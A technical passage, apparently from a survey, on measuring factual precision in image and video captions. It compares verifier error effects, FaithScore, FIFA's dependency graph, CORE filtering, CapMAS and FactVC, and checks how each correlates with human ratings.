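The first term is the share of statements that are true and pass the check, and the second is the share that are false but pass anyway. Suppose that $s$ and $c$ are both 85%, and that two models' captions have true precisions of 0.95 and 0.80. The first model scores $0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.815$ and the second $0.85 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.71$. Both scores are lower than the true precision, and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.15 to 0.105.

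In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $s + c - 1$, which is 0.7 here. Scoring more captions reduces random variation but doesn't restore the gap, because the averages still converge to 0.815 and 0.71.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the effect, because the two kinds of mistake pull the score in opposite directions. Jain and colleagues cite a finding that language models used as judges accept about 96% of valid outputs but flag fewer than 25% of invalid ones. That finding isn't specific to checking images, but it gives a useful picture of a lenient judge. The opposite case is an object check that DualFact uses to sort errors into types. It found 59.95% of the objects that should have been visible in a video and correctly rejected 82.81% of the absent ones. If each of these checkers were the verifier, the same two models would score as follows:

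| Verifier | True statements accepted | False statements caught | True precision 0.95 appears as | True precision 0.80 appears as | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 85% | 85% | 0.815 | 0.710 | 0.105 |
| Lenient judge | 96% | 25% | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.032 |
| DualFact's object check | 60% | 83% | 0.578 | 0.514 | 0.064 |

The lenient judge is the most misleading of the three because it makes the worse model look almost as good as the better one, whose score happens to be exactly right.

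An evaluator who knows $s$ and $c$ can undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured precision} - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}.$$

For the worked example, $(0.815 - 0.15)/0.7$ gives back 0.95. The correction requires a sample of statements with human labels, including enough false ones to estimate $c$. It also works badly for a poor verifier. With the lenient judge, the denominator is 0.21, so a one-point error in the measured score becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected score.

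Chance also affects the score of a single short caption. If the verifier from the worked example makes its mistakes independently, it accepts all seven statements of caption A only 32% of the time ($0.85^7$). On average, caption A scores 85% instead of 100%, and caption B scores 65% instead of 71%. A low score for one caption is therefore a reason to read the rejected statements before attributing it to the captioner. For instance, GPT-4o accepted only 62.8% of the statements in detailed captions written by people, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its limited understanding of images.

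The formula preserves the ranking of two captioners only if $s$ and $c$ are the same for both. Suppose one captioner has a true precision of 0.90 and describes small details, so the verifier accepts only 85% of its true statements. Another has a true precision of 0.85 but describes only large, obvious objects, so the verifier accepts 95% of its true statements. If the verifier catches 85% of the false statements from both, the first scores 0.78 and the second 0.83, so the less accurate captioner ranks higher.

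### When captioner and verifier are related

Error rates could also differ between captioners because the verifier makes some of the same mistakes as one of them. If a captioner mistakes a whisk for a fork, a closely related verifier may do the same and accept the false statement.

Oguz and colleagues think they found such an effect, which they call a consistency bias between models. Their captioner and verifier both belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family. On cooking videos, they report 88.07% for the verifier on role facts from human annotation and 93.41% on role facts from the captioner. For relations, the figures are 79.89% and 95.78%. The furniture videos show the same pattern, with 79.93% and 83.33% for roles and 78.29% and 91.12% for relations.

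However, these pairs of numbers measure different things. The annotated facts came with planted false versions, so 88.07% and 79.89% are accuracies on a mixture of true and false facts. The captioner's facts weren't labeled true or false, so the other figures can only be the share that the verifier accepted. A verifier that accepted everything would get 100% on the captioner's facts and about 50% on an even mixture of true and false ones.

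A simpler explanation than bias is that the captioner's facts may have been easier to check. A captioner doesn't have to cover everything and will often mention what is plain to see. The annotators had to fill in every tool and location the video supported, and the planted errors were designed to be plausible.

The user study helps decide between these readings. For roles, people judging the facts against the video accepted 84.30% and labeled another 7.56% as visible but not essential to the step. The total, 91.86%, is close to the verifier's 93.41%, so bias isn't needed to explain the result for roles.

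The discrepancy is harder to explain for relations. People accepted 60.34% and put another 18.10% in the visible-but-inessential group, for a total of 78.44%, while the verifier accepted 95.78%. If the user study is representative, the verifier must have accepted at least 80% of the relations that people considered hallucinated. But its accuracy on the annotated facts was 79.89%, so it accepted at most about 40% of the false relations there, assuming equal numbers of true and planted false ones.

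So the verifier seems to have been worse at detecting the captioner's real mistakes than planted ones. This may be because the two models belong to the same family, but there could be other reasons. The verifier had been trained on planted errors of the same kind, and the mistakes a captioner makes when describing a video may be harder to detect than errors a language model generates without access to it. Separating these explanations would require running a verifier from another family on the same facts and comparing both verifiers with human labels.

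The same concern applies to older results. Jing and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier when they ranked six captioning models, and LLaVA-1.5, which was one of the six, came first with a FaithScore of 0.857. It may have been the best of the six, but it could also have missed more of its own mistakes than of the other models' mistakes. Choosing a verifier from a different developer is an easy precaution, although models from different developers may still miss some of the same mistakes.

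### How good are verifiers in late 2026?

Most of the accuracy figures above are for models now well behind the best available, and current models are much better at simple visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

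If a verifier accepted 97% of true statements and caught 97% of false ones, true precisions of 0.95 and 0.80 would be measured as 0.923 and 0.782, a gap of 0.141 instead of 0.15. An accuracy of 97% is probably too optimistic for a caption verifier, because the exam mixes text and image questions, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning, which often reduces mistakes, also helped much less with perception than with text.

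The average for the same five models fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. A metric that checks each statement once can therefore give the same caption different scores from one run to the next. Errors also add up over a long caption. If a checker has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each true statement, a flawless caption with 30 statements would get a perfect score only about 40% of the time.

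Perception is also a weak point in other recent tests. In *StateSight* (2026), where models reconstruct spatial arrangements from images, the most common error was seeing or reconstructing the image wrongly, ahead of faulty reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) counts failures on 387 visual reasoning tasks, pooled over four pairs of systems. Models misidentified an object, person or role 181 times, and letting them work in an agent loop (several steps instead of a single answer) reduced this to 147.

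The loop made almost no difference to another mistake, assuming that two things line up in space because they overlap in the picture. This happened 102 times without the loop and 101 times with it. A caption verifier could easily make the same mistake about a whisk that passes in front of a bowl. But these tasks are harder than checking "There is a bowl," so the counts are not estimates of a verifier's error rate.

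A good score on a general perception test is also weak evidence of accuracy on the kinds of statement the test hardly covers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions, including 156 about color and 131 about counting, but only ten about actions and interactions and ten about semantic relations. "The cook pours the milk into the eggs" belongs in those two small categories, and verifiers are known to have trouble with who did what to what. Anyone using a current model as a verifier would do better to label a few hundred statements from their own captions and estimate $s$ and $c$ separately for objects, attributes and relations.

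### Which frames the verifier sees

A video verifier usually receives a sample of frames instead of the whole video, and the sample can miss the evidence. Suppose the cooking clip lasts ten seconds and the pouring takes one and a half. With four evenly spaced frames, two and a half seconds apart, there is a 60% chance that at least one shows the pouring. With eight, at least one always shows it. If all the frames miss it, the verifier receives only images of a cook, a bowl and a whisk, and may reject a true statement about the milk.

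Even a frame from the right moment may not be enough to check a statement. A still image of a jug tilted over a bowl doesn't show whether milk is flowing, and checking that the cook pours before stirring requires frames from both actions in the right order. DualFact avoids part of the problem by using short clips that annotators cut around a single action. A long, unedited video would require many more frames or a way to find the relevant moment for each statement.

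Adding frames also increases false detections if the verifier checks each frame separately and accepts any object it finds in at least one. If it wrongly detects a fork in 3% of frames, and these errors are independent, it will find a fork somewhere in eight frames 22% of the time. DualFact's object check follows this rule, but its larger problem was missing about 40% of the objects that should have been visible. Some of those may have been small or hidden behind a hand, so more frames would not necessarily have helped.

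### What it costs to check a caption

Jain and colleagues counted an average of 29.3 statements per CapMAS caption. Checking each statement separately therefore takes about 29 model calls per caption, or about 29,300 for a test set of 1,000 images. Each call is small because the verifier only has to produce one word, and the calls can run in parallel.

Jain and colleagues measured 115.31 seconds per image for the full CapMAS pipeline on an A100 graphics processor, against 8.66 seconds for plain captioning. Verification alone takes less time than that, since the pipeline also writes five captions, merges them, splits the result and rewrites it at the end. According to Lee and colleagues, the rewriting takes most of the time, and a metric doesn't need it.

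Another option is to send all the statements in one call and ask for a list of verdicts, as Jain and colleagues did for their training reward. This cuts the number of calls by a factor of about 29, but the statements are no longer checked in isolation. That may be acceptable for a reward that has to score many thousands of captions during training, but separate calls seem safer for a published comparison between models. Repeating each check a few times would also show how stable the verdicts are.

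## Turning the verdicts into a score

Once the verifier has judged every statement, a metric has to combine the verdicts into one number. Suppose a caption has $n$ statements $e_1, \dots, e_n$, and $s(e_k)$ is 1 if the verifier accepts statement $e_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. FaithScore is then

$$\text{FaithScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, s(e_k).$$

The weights $w_k$ would let an evaluator count some statements more than others, but Jing and colleagues set them all to 1. The score is therefore factual precision, the fraction of statements the verifier judges to be true. If every verdict is correct, caption A scores 7/7 and caption B scores 5/7.

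The formula divides by the number of statements, so using other weights can push the score above 1. For example, giving the pouring in caption A a weight of 2 would produce a score of 8/7. Dividing by the sum of the weights fixes this. *MAD-Fact* (2025) does this when it weights the claims in long text answers by importance.

### Scoring clauses instead of statements

FaithScore also has a sentence-level version, which counts clauses. If an answer has $S$ descriptive clauses and $S_h$ of them contain at least one hallucination, the score is

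$$1 - \frac{S_h}{S}.$$

Caption A has no internal punctuation, so it is a single clause and scores 1. Caption B is also a single clause and scores 0. The version of B with a comma before "stirring with a fork" has two clauses and scores 0.5.

The two versions can rank models differently. These are the results on LLaVA-1k, a set of questions about 1,000 photographs:

| Model | Share of true statements | Share of clauses without an error |
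|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.857 | 0.771 |
| LLaVA | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.809 | 0.724 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.648 |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.534 | 0.486 |

LLaVA drops from second place to fourth, and mPLUG-Owl rises from fourth to second, probably because mPLUG-Owl's false statements are concentrated in fewer clauses. In the human evaluation, a descriptive clause contained about two statements on average. If errors fell at random, the share of clauses with no false statements would be roughly the square of the share of true statements, which gives 0.70 for LLaVA and 0.51 for mPLUG-Owl. LLaVA's actual share matches its estimate, but mPLUG-Owl's is much higher.

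I would use the statement version for most purposes, since the clause version depends on where a model puts its commas.

### FIFA's dependency graph

A verifier that judges statements separately can contradict itself. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, noticed this when checking computer-generated images against the prompts behind them. A model would deny that there was a motorcycle in the image and then agree that the motorcycle was blue. Their solution was to record which questions presuppose which others. FIFA, which has a video model answer one yes-or-no question per statement, applies the same idea in three steps:

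1. A language model lists the questions that each question presupposes. "Does the cook stir with the fork?" presupposes "Is there a cook?" and "Is there a fork?"
2. A statement gets credit only if its own answer and the answers to its prerequisites are all yes.
3. The score is the average credit over all statements.

If $s_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $P(i)$ is the set of questions that question $i$ presupposes, the formula is

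$$\hat{s}_i = s_i \prod_{j \in P(i)} s_j, \qquad \text{FIFA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{s}_i.$$

Jing and colleagues illustrate this with a caption about a person who puts on red clothes before running out of a door. The caption yields eight questions, and the video model answers yes to five, which would give a score of 5/8, or 0.625. But two of those five depend on questions the model answered no to, so they earn no credit and the score falls to 3/8, or 0.375.

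For caption B, suppose the verifier correctly finds no fork but wrongly accepts "The cook stirs with the fork." A plain average gives 6/7. The graph removes the credit for that statement, bringing the score to the correct 5/7.

The graph is meant to remove inconsistencies between verdicts, and it can only lower a score. With a perfect verifier and correct links it changes nothing, because a statement can't be true if something it presupposes is false. Removing the graph reduced FIFA's correlation with human ratings from 63.06 to 58.53 (Pearson's r, times 100, averaged over captioning and video generation). With 60 samples per task, this is only modest evidence that the graph helps.

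### What one wrong verdict costs

The drawback is that a wrong verdict on an object also affects every statement that presupposes it. If the verifier misses the cook in caption A, which has no errors, a plain average falls from 7/7 to 6/7. With the graph, the statements about pouring and stirring also lose credit, so the score falls to 4/7.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the object verdicts are. The table gives expected scores for captions A and B, assuming that the verifier makes its mistakes independently:

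| Verifier accuracy | Aggregation | Caption A | Caption B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on everything | Plain average | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.200 |
| 85% on everything | Graph | 0.769 | 0.584 | 0.185 |
| 100% on objects, 85% on actions | Plain average | 0.957 | 0.714 | 0.243 |
| 100% on objects, 85% on actions | Graph | 0.957 | 0.693 | 0.264 |

When the verifier is equally unreliable on everything, the graph lowers both scores and slightly narrows the gap between them. When it is reliable on objects, the graph widens the gap. Real verifiers are somewhere in between. The best model that Cho and colleagues tested agreed with people on 83.0% of questions about objects, 77.2% about relations and 62.3% about attributes. Objects were therefore the best choice for the top of the graph, but about one object answer in six was still wrong. (Those were 2023 models, and current ones should do better.)

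An invented object also counts several times. The details of the "small silver fork," for example, add two more false statements to caption B. A perfect verifier would reject them all without a graph, so the repetition comes from splitting the caption into statements. The graph only ensures that none of them passes by chance.

One alternative is to drop dependent questions from the total when their prerequisite fails. Caption B would then score 5/6, no matter how many details it gave about the fork. This counts the invention once, but it penalizes an elaborate invention no more than a plain one. Jing and colleagues' formula instead divides by all $n$ questions, and their example keeps all eight in the denominator, although they describe dependent questions as "skipped," which sounds like dropping them from the total.

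The links can also be wrong. Annotators judged 99.04% of FIFA's links valid, but that figure doesn't measure how many links are missing. A worked example in FIFA's prompt describes three people standing next to an elephant along a river. It makes the question "Is the elephant next to the river?" depend on there being a river and three people, but not on there being an elephant. If the video showed four people, a true statement about the elephant would lose its credit.

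### How far a zero travels

According to the paper's text, a "no" rules out all downstream questions, but in the formula it zeroes only those linked directly to the question answered "no". The formula multiplies by the original answers $s_j$, not the corrected scores $\hat{s}_j$, so the zero isn't passed on any further.

Most of FIFA's worked examples list only the nearest prerequisites. One describes a Pomeranian in a wrestling costume with bright green tights. The color question presupposes the tights, the tights presuppose the costume, and the costume presupposes the dog. Suppose that the verifier finds no Pomeranian but answers yes to the other eleven questions:

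| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| FIFA's formula | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Zero passed all the way down | 2/12 = 0.17 |

Under the formula, only the costume and the face paint lose credit along with the dog. The tights keep theirs, and so does their color. Passing the zero all the way down requires working from the top of the graph and using

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i \prod_{j \in P(i)} \hat{s}_j.$$

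*FIHA* (2024), which tests vision-language models on images, avoids the problem by making every other question about an object depend directly on the question of whether the object exists. If a model gets that question wrong, all its other answers about the object count as wrong too.

The full version matches the stated intention, but it isn't clearly better. If the video does show a Pomeranian and the verifier misses it, an accurate caption's score falls from 12/12 to 2/12 under the full version, but only to 9/12 under the formula. The cooking captions get the same scores either way because both actions depend directly on the objects. Anyone comparing FIFA scores for long captions should check which rule the code follows.

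### Repeated and trivial statements

Repeating a statement or adding one that is almost certain to be true raises an average, just as padding with negative statements does. Caption B's score would again rise from 5/7 to 8/10 if the caption continued, "The cook adds the milk to the eggs. The cook is a person and has a head."

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far this can go in text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts, then scored them with FActScore:

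| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with trivial facts. CORE reduced that to 0.68%.

CORE is a filter between splitting and checking. It selects a set of statements in which no statement implies another, and it limits how many may lack support in the sentence they came from. Among the sets that qualify, it takes the one with the highest total weight. The weight of a statement $c$ depends on a list $H$ of trivial claims, such as "this person exists":

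$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big).$$

A statement that is 90% likely given a trivial claim has a weight of at most 0.11, while one that is 1% likely under every claim on the list has a weight of 4.6. Statements that follow from a trivial claim do not count toward the score.

This method would need some care with captions because their statements overlap so much. "The cook stirs with the whisk" implies that there is a cook and that there is a whisk, so CORE can't keep all three statements. If all weights were equal, the largest permitted set for caption C would be its five objects. Both actions would be dropped, including the false one about pouring eggs into milk, and C would score 5/5. With its own weights, CORE would probably keep the actions because they are harder to guess. The set would then be the pouring, the stirring and the bowl, and captions B and C would each score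 2/3.

Jiang and colleagues don't claim that CORE prevents every way of inflating the score, and it relies on other models to judge whether one statement implies another. A first step that takes less work is to avoid creating duplicates when splitting the text into statements. In a manual check of 30 prompts, Cho and colleagues found that 97.5% of their questions were unique, compared with 65.4% for TIFA, an earlier metric for generated images.

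Telling the decomposer not to repeat itself may not be enough. FIFA's prompt includes this instruction, but its worked example about a fruit bowl includes two questions about whether the bananas are in the bowl. Another example includes a question about whether a boy has arms. Decomposers tend to follow the examples they are given, so these are worth correcting. FIFA's event-level facts also repeat information from the atomic statements, but deliberately.

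### Averaging over many captions

A model's score covers many captions, and there are two common ways to combine them. With $T_k$ true statements out of $n_k$ in caption $k$, and $N$ captions in total, they are

$$\text{per-caption average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{T_k}{n_k}, \qquad \text{pooled score} = \frac{\sum_k T_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

A per-caption average gives every caption equal weight, while a pooled score gives every statement equal weight, so long captions count for more. Suppose one model writes a short caption with 3 of 3 statements true and a long one with 20 of 30 true, and another model writes two captions with 8 of 10 true in each. The first model scores higher on the per-caption average (0.83 to 0.80) but lower on the pooled score (0.70 to 0.80).

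The per-caption average suits someone reading one caption at a time, while the pooled score is better for estimating how many errors a large collection of captions contains. FActScore averages per response, and FaithScore and FIFA both define their scores for a single text, so averaging per caption is the natural way to extend them to a collection. A paper should still state which of the two scores it reports.

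A description of the score should also explain how it treats captions with no statements, such as a refusal to describe the video, because 0/0 is undefined. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) assigns zero to long text answers that contain no claims. Leaving such cases out can make a model look better than it is. In one of the paper's reproductions, a model trained with the KnowRL method improved from 2.00 to 5.71 on short factual questions, but it declined to answer most of them and the metric ignored refusals.

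### Why length belongs next to the score

Longer captions can lower precision by giving a model more chances to make mistakes, or raise it by adding true statements that dilute a serious mistake. InstructBLIP's FaithScore was 0.94 when it wrote concise captions and 0.81 on the LLaVA-1k questions, which usually drew longer answers. The tasks differed too, so length may not explain the whole drop. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tracked precision through long text answers that got the key information wrong, and found that precision started low and rose as the answers went on.

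Some text metrics build length into the score. F1@K, which Amatya and colleagues use, combines precision with a rough stand-in for coverage: the number of true statements divided by a fixed target $K$, up to a maximum of 1. The result is the harmonic mean of the two. It depends heavily on $K$, as the cooking captions show:

| Caption | Precision | F1@3 | F1@7 | F1@14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
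| B (invented fork) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| D (stirring only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Caption D beats B with a target of three statements but loses to it with a target of seven. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of target changed their results more than any of the training methods they compared. A single target also makes little sense for a mixed set of videos, since a crowded street market has far more to describe than a bowl of eggs.

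*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops the target and reports precision next to the average number of true statements. For the cooking clip, that would be 100% and 7 for caption A, 71% and 5 for B, and 100% and 3 for D.

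## How well the scores match human judgment

To validate a metric, researchers have people rate a set of captions, score the same captions with the metric, and compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. Pearson's r measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same with their ranks. Kendall's τ compares the number of caption pairs that the ratings and scores put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. All three range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no correlation, and papers on these metrics usually multiply them by 100.

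The result depends heavily on what people have to rate. Suppose one group rates the five cooking captions only for truth, and another rates how well they describe the cooking step. Both use a scale from 1 to 5, and all the ratings are invented:

| Caption | Factual precision | Rating for truth | Rating as a description of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 7/7 | 5 | 5 |
| B (invented fork) | 5/7 | 4 | 3 |
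| C (milk and eggs swapped) | 6/7 | 4 | 2 |
| D (stirring only) | 3/3 | 5 | 2 |
| E (lemon) | 5/5 | 5 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between factual precision and the ratings is 92 for the first group and −4 for the second, although the metric's scores are the same in both cases.

### FaithScore and its human ratings

For FaithScore, Jing and colleagues took the human ratings from the same annotations that they used to test its filter and verifiers. Three annotators had gone through 180 answers about photographs, and the share of facts they marked as hallucinated determined an answer's rating:

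| Rating | Hallucinated facts |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | Less than a third |
| 3 | From a third to a half |
| 2 | More than half |
| 1 | All |

FaithScore's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 48.2. SPICE reached 20.2, CLIPScore 19.8 and CHAIR 16.8 (with its sign reversed, because a higher CHAIR score means more hallucination). BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which need reference answers, had negative correlations, from −1.9 to −12.2.

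FaithScore's lead is large, but its correlation of 48.2 is still moderate. A straight line through the scores would account for about 23% of the variation in the ratings. With 180 answers, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 36 to 59.

The test's design also favors FaithScore. The human rating is factual precision rounded to five grades, and the annotators started from a list of facts that ChatGPT had written, as it does for the metric. So the correlation mostly shows how closely the program matches people carrying out the same steps by hand. This is useful, especially since the annotators needed 213 seconds per answer and the program takes about 4 seconds for a long one. But it doesn't show that readers who judged the answers without splitting them into atomic facts would rank them the same way.

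The human ratings are somewhat noisy, so no metric can be expected to match them perfectly. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

FaithScore's correlation with human judgment was higher when it used a more accurate verifier. Jing and colleagues compared three verifiers on this point, and the correlation was 31.9 with the least accurate, 41.8 with the next and 48.2 with the most accurate. A current verifier would probably do better still, so 48.2 reflects the particular 2023 model used more than statement-by-statement checking in general.

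Many users only want to know which of two models hallucinates less. There is little evidence that FaithScore ranks models correctly, because the test included only two. The human evaluation gave LLaVA 77.1% and InstructBLIP 78.0%, and FaithScore gave them 70.0% and 71.7%. The order is the same, but a random ranking of two models would match the human one half the time.

### Choosing the more factual of two captions

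Lee and colleagues tested the CapMAS factuality score with a simpler question. They had LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP each describe 100 images from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with detailed human captions, and asked people which of the two captions was more factual. After dropping the pairs that were about equally factual, they compared the human choices with those of three metrics:

| Metric | Evidence for each verdict | Spearman correlation |
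|---|---|---|
| CapMAS factuality score | Image and reference caption | 70.2 |
| FActScore | Reference caption | 67.9 |
| FaithScore | Image | 62.5 |

These differences are small. If each metric's output is a simple choice between two captions, and each captioner wins about half the time, the correlations correspond to agreement with people on about 85%, 84% and 81% of pairs. With at most 100 pairs, the CapMAS score's lead over FActScore is about one pair. Dropping the near-ties makes the task easier for all three metrics, since metrics are most likely to err on close cases.

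The gap between FActScore and the CapMAS score grew much wider when Lee and colleagues added captions that people had written for the same images, in a different style from the DOCCI references. FActScore's correlation fell from 67.9 to 18.3, while the CapMAS score's fell only to 61.4. The human captions were clearly more factual than the models', but FActScore gave them low scores, probably because it could check their details only against the reference caption.

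### Captions with planted errors

The test with damaged captions, in which CIDEr gave higher scores to false relations than to true ones, also included the CapMAS score. GPT-4o had altered DOCCI's human-written captions by adding a plausible object, changing some attributes or changing spatial relations. For metrics that need a reference, Lee and colleagues used captions that other people had written for the same images.

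| Caption | CapMAS factuality score | ALOHa | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62.8 | 36.2 | 81.3 |
| Added object | 52.3 | 31.5 | 81.0 |
| Changed attributes | 60.9 | 34.3 | 80.9 |
| Changed relations | 51.9 | 36.9 | 81.4 |

Of the three scores, only CapMAS ranks the correct captions first. ALOHa, which checks objects, scores captions with false relations slightly higher than the correct ones, and CLIPScore hardly changes. One reason is that CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, processes at most 77 tokens, so it misses the end of a long description. The instruction for changing attributes specified changes in the latter part of the caption.

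A perfect judge would give the correct captions 100, so the score of 62.8 means that GPT-4o rejected about 37% of true statements.

This means the score can't be read as the percentage of a caption that is true. GPT-4V's captions scored 77.1 in the paper's main experiment, which may have used a different set of images. GPT-4V is very unlikely to have been more accurate than careful human describers, and its statements were probably just easier to confirm. Idefics2-8B, whose captions are very short, scored even higher, at 85.2.

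Second, the scores understate real differences between captioners. Even if GPT-4o caught every false statement, it would accept only 62.8% of the true ones, so a 10-point gap would shrink to 6.3 points.

GPT-4o's limited understanding of images may not be the only cause of the low score. It may also have doubted some details because the person who wrote the reference caption hadn't mentioned them. Running the test again without the references would show how much each cause contributed.

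The sizes of the drops are also a little puzzling. An added object lowered the score by 10.5 points. If GPT-4o rejected everything about the new object and judged the rest as before, the additions would have to make up a sixth of all the statements. That is a lot, given that the instruction asked for "a very brief part" about the object. One possible explanation is that an obvious invention makes GPT-4o more suspicious of the statements around it. (The printed instructions for adding objects and changing attributes carry each other's labels. The results seem to have the right labels, because only the added-object captions score higher than the originals on BLEU and METEOR, as one would expect of longer text.)

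False attributes lowered the score by only 1.9 points, yet they caused the largest drop in CLAIR, which compares a caption with references. CLAIR also ran on GPT-4o here, so the changes were apparently large enough for GPT-4o to detect when it compared two texts, but it seems to have been worse at detecting them when it judged short statements against the image. An evaluator who cares about colors and materials should therefore test for them separately.

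GPT-4o both planted the errors and judged them, so the test doesn't show how well the score detects the mistakes that captioning models make on their own.

### FIFA's test on video

For FIFA, Jing and colleagues used 60 samples for each of two tasks. In the first, Video-LLaVA and Video-LLaMA each described 30 videos. In the second, two other models generated videos from 30 written prompts. Three annotators rated how faithfully each text and video matched, from 1 to 5.

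| Task | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing about a video | 58.20 | 62.96 | 53.20 |
| Generating a video from text | 67.92 | 77.50 | 64.25 |

On the first task, the next-highest Pearson correlations were 45.74 for METEOR, 43.77 for BERTScore (which compares a text with a reference using a language model's word representations) and 41.12 for BLEU-4. CLIPScore had almost no correlation, at 4.58. On the second task, BLIP-BLEU came second, at 57.67.

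FIFA came first on both tasks, and the paper reports its lead as statistically significant. But with 60 samples, the size of any correlation is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 58.20 runs from 38 to 73. Only 10 of the 30 videos were for plain captioning, and the rest were for detailed descriptions and complex questions, so the evidence about captions comes from 20 texts.

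With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the verifier, the average Pearson correlation with human judgment over both tasks was 63.06. The 7B version gave 56.25 and the 32B version 46.46, although the 32B version answered more of the individual questions correctly than the 7B version (76.3% to 73.4%). Jing and colleagues conclude that more accurate verifiers tend to give better correlations. That is plausible, and FaithScore's results support it, but the 32B model doesn't fit the pattern. Either chance moved these correlations by several points, or the 32B model made its mistakes on questions that affected the correlation more.

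### FactVC compares instead of checking

FactVC is often grouped with the metrics above because it also measures factual errors in video captions, but it works quite differently. Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, built it on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors) that are similar when an image and a text match. FactVC doesn't split a caption into statements or use a vision-language model to answer questions.

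CLIP learned from pairs of images and texts on the internet, so Liu and Wan first fine-tuned it on video captions. They took human captions and made correct variants by translating them into German or French and back, or by simplifying the sentences. They then corrupted these automatically by changing a person's gender or age, swapping objects or adjectives, inserting or deleting actions, or adding garbled text. The fine-tuning has two goals. One is to match each correct sentence to its own video instead of other videos. The other is to give the correct sentence a higher similarity $s^+$ than its corrupted version's $s^-$, by minimizing

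$$\sum \max(0,\; M - s^+ + s^-),$$

where $M$ is the margin by which the correct sentence should win.

The score combines two similarities. For a video $V$ with frames $f_k$ and a caption $T$ with words $x_j$,

$$\text{FactVC}(V) = (1-\alpha)\,S_c + \alpha\,S_f,$$

$$S_c = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{k} E_v(f_k),\; E_t(T)\Big), \qquad S_f = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_j \in T}\;\max_{f_i \in V}\;\cos\big(E_v(f_i),\, E_t(x_j)\big).$$

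Here $E_v$ and $E_t$ are the parts of CLIP that turn frames and text into vectors, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. $S_c$ compares the whole caption with the average frame. $S_f$ finds the best-matching frame for each word and averages these matches. Liu and Wan set $\alpha$ to 0.75, which gives $S_f$ three times the weight of $S_c$. An evaluator can also use a reference caption in place of the video, or average the two results.

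To test the metric, Liu and Wan built two datasets, each with captions from six models. Three graduate students rated whole captions from 1 to 5 and marked every sentence and word that contained an error. The table shows Pearson correlations with the ratings of whole captions, multiplied by 100.

| | ActivityNet-Fact (human activities) | YouCook2-Fact (cooking) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 200 | 100 |
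| Captions | 1,200 | 600 |
| Sentences | 3,834 | 4,080 |
| Captions with an error | 81.9% | 98.3% |
| Sentences with an error | 51.4% | 59.6% |
| Words in error | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| FactVC with the video | 46.2 | 40.8 |
| FactVC with a reference caption | 51.1 | 58.4 |
| FactVC with both | 55.1 | 60.6 |

Over both datasets, 56% of the sentences had errors. The captioning models date from 2018 to 2022, so this says little about current ones.

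FactVC did better than the other metrics Liu and Wan tested. EMScore, an earlier metric based on CLIP, reached 30.5 on the activity videos and 34.6 on the cooking videos when given only the video. Fine-tuning accounts for much of FactVC's lead over EMScore, since FactVC without it reached only 34.9 on the activity videos. A reference caption was more useful than the video on both datasets. FactVC therefore works best when someone has already written a good caption, although people need it least in that case.

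The correlations mostly reflect a few kinds of error. On the activity videos, 38.1% of the errors concerned actions, 25.5% people, 19.9% objects and 6.6% adjectives. Another 5.1% came from garbled text, and everything else, including wrong relations, made up 4.8%. On the cooking videos, 92.3% of the errors concerned objects. Annotators were also told to judge each sentence by itself and ignore the order of events. A metric could therefore do well on these datasets without detecting wrong relations or steps in the wrong order.

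### What a similarity score leaves out

An evaluator who gets 5/7 for caption B can look at the two rejected statements and see that both mention the fork. FactVC gives only a number, such as 0.6, with no individual statements to check. The word with the weakest match isn't a reliable clue to the error either, because words like "of" and "with" don't look like anything in particular.

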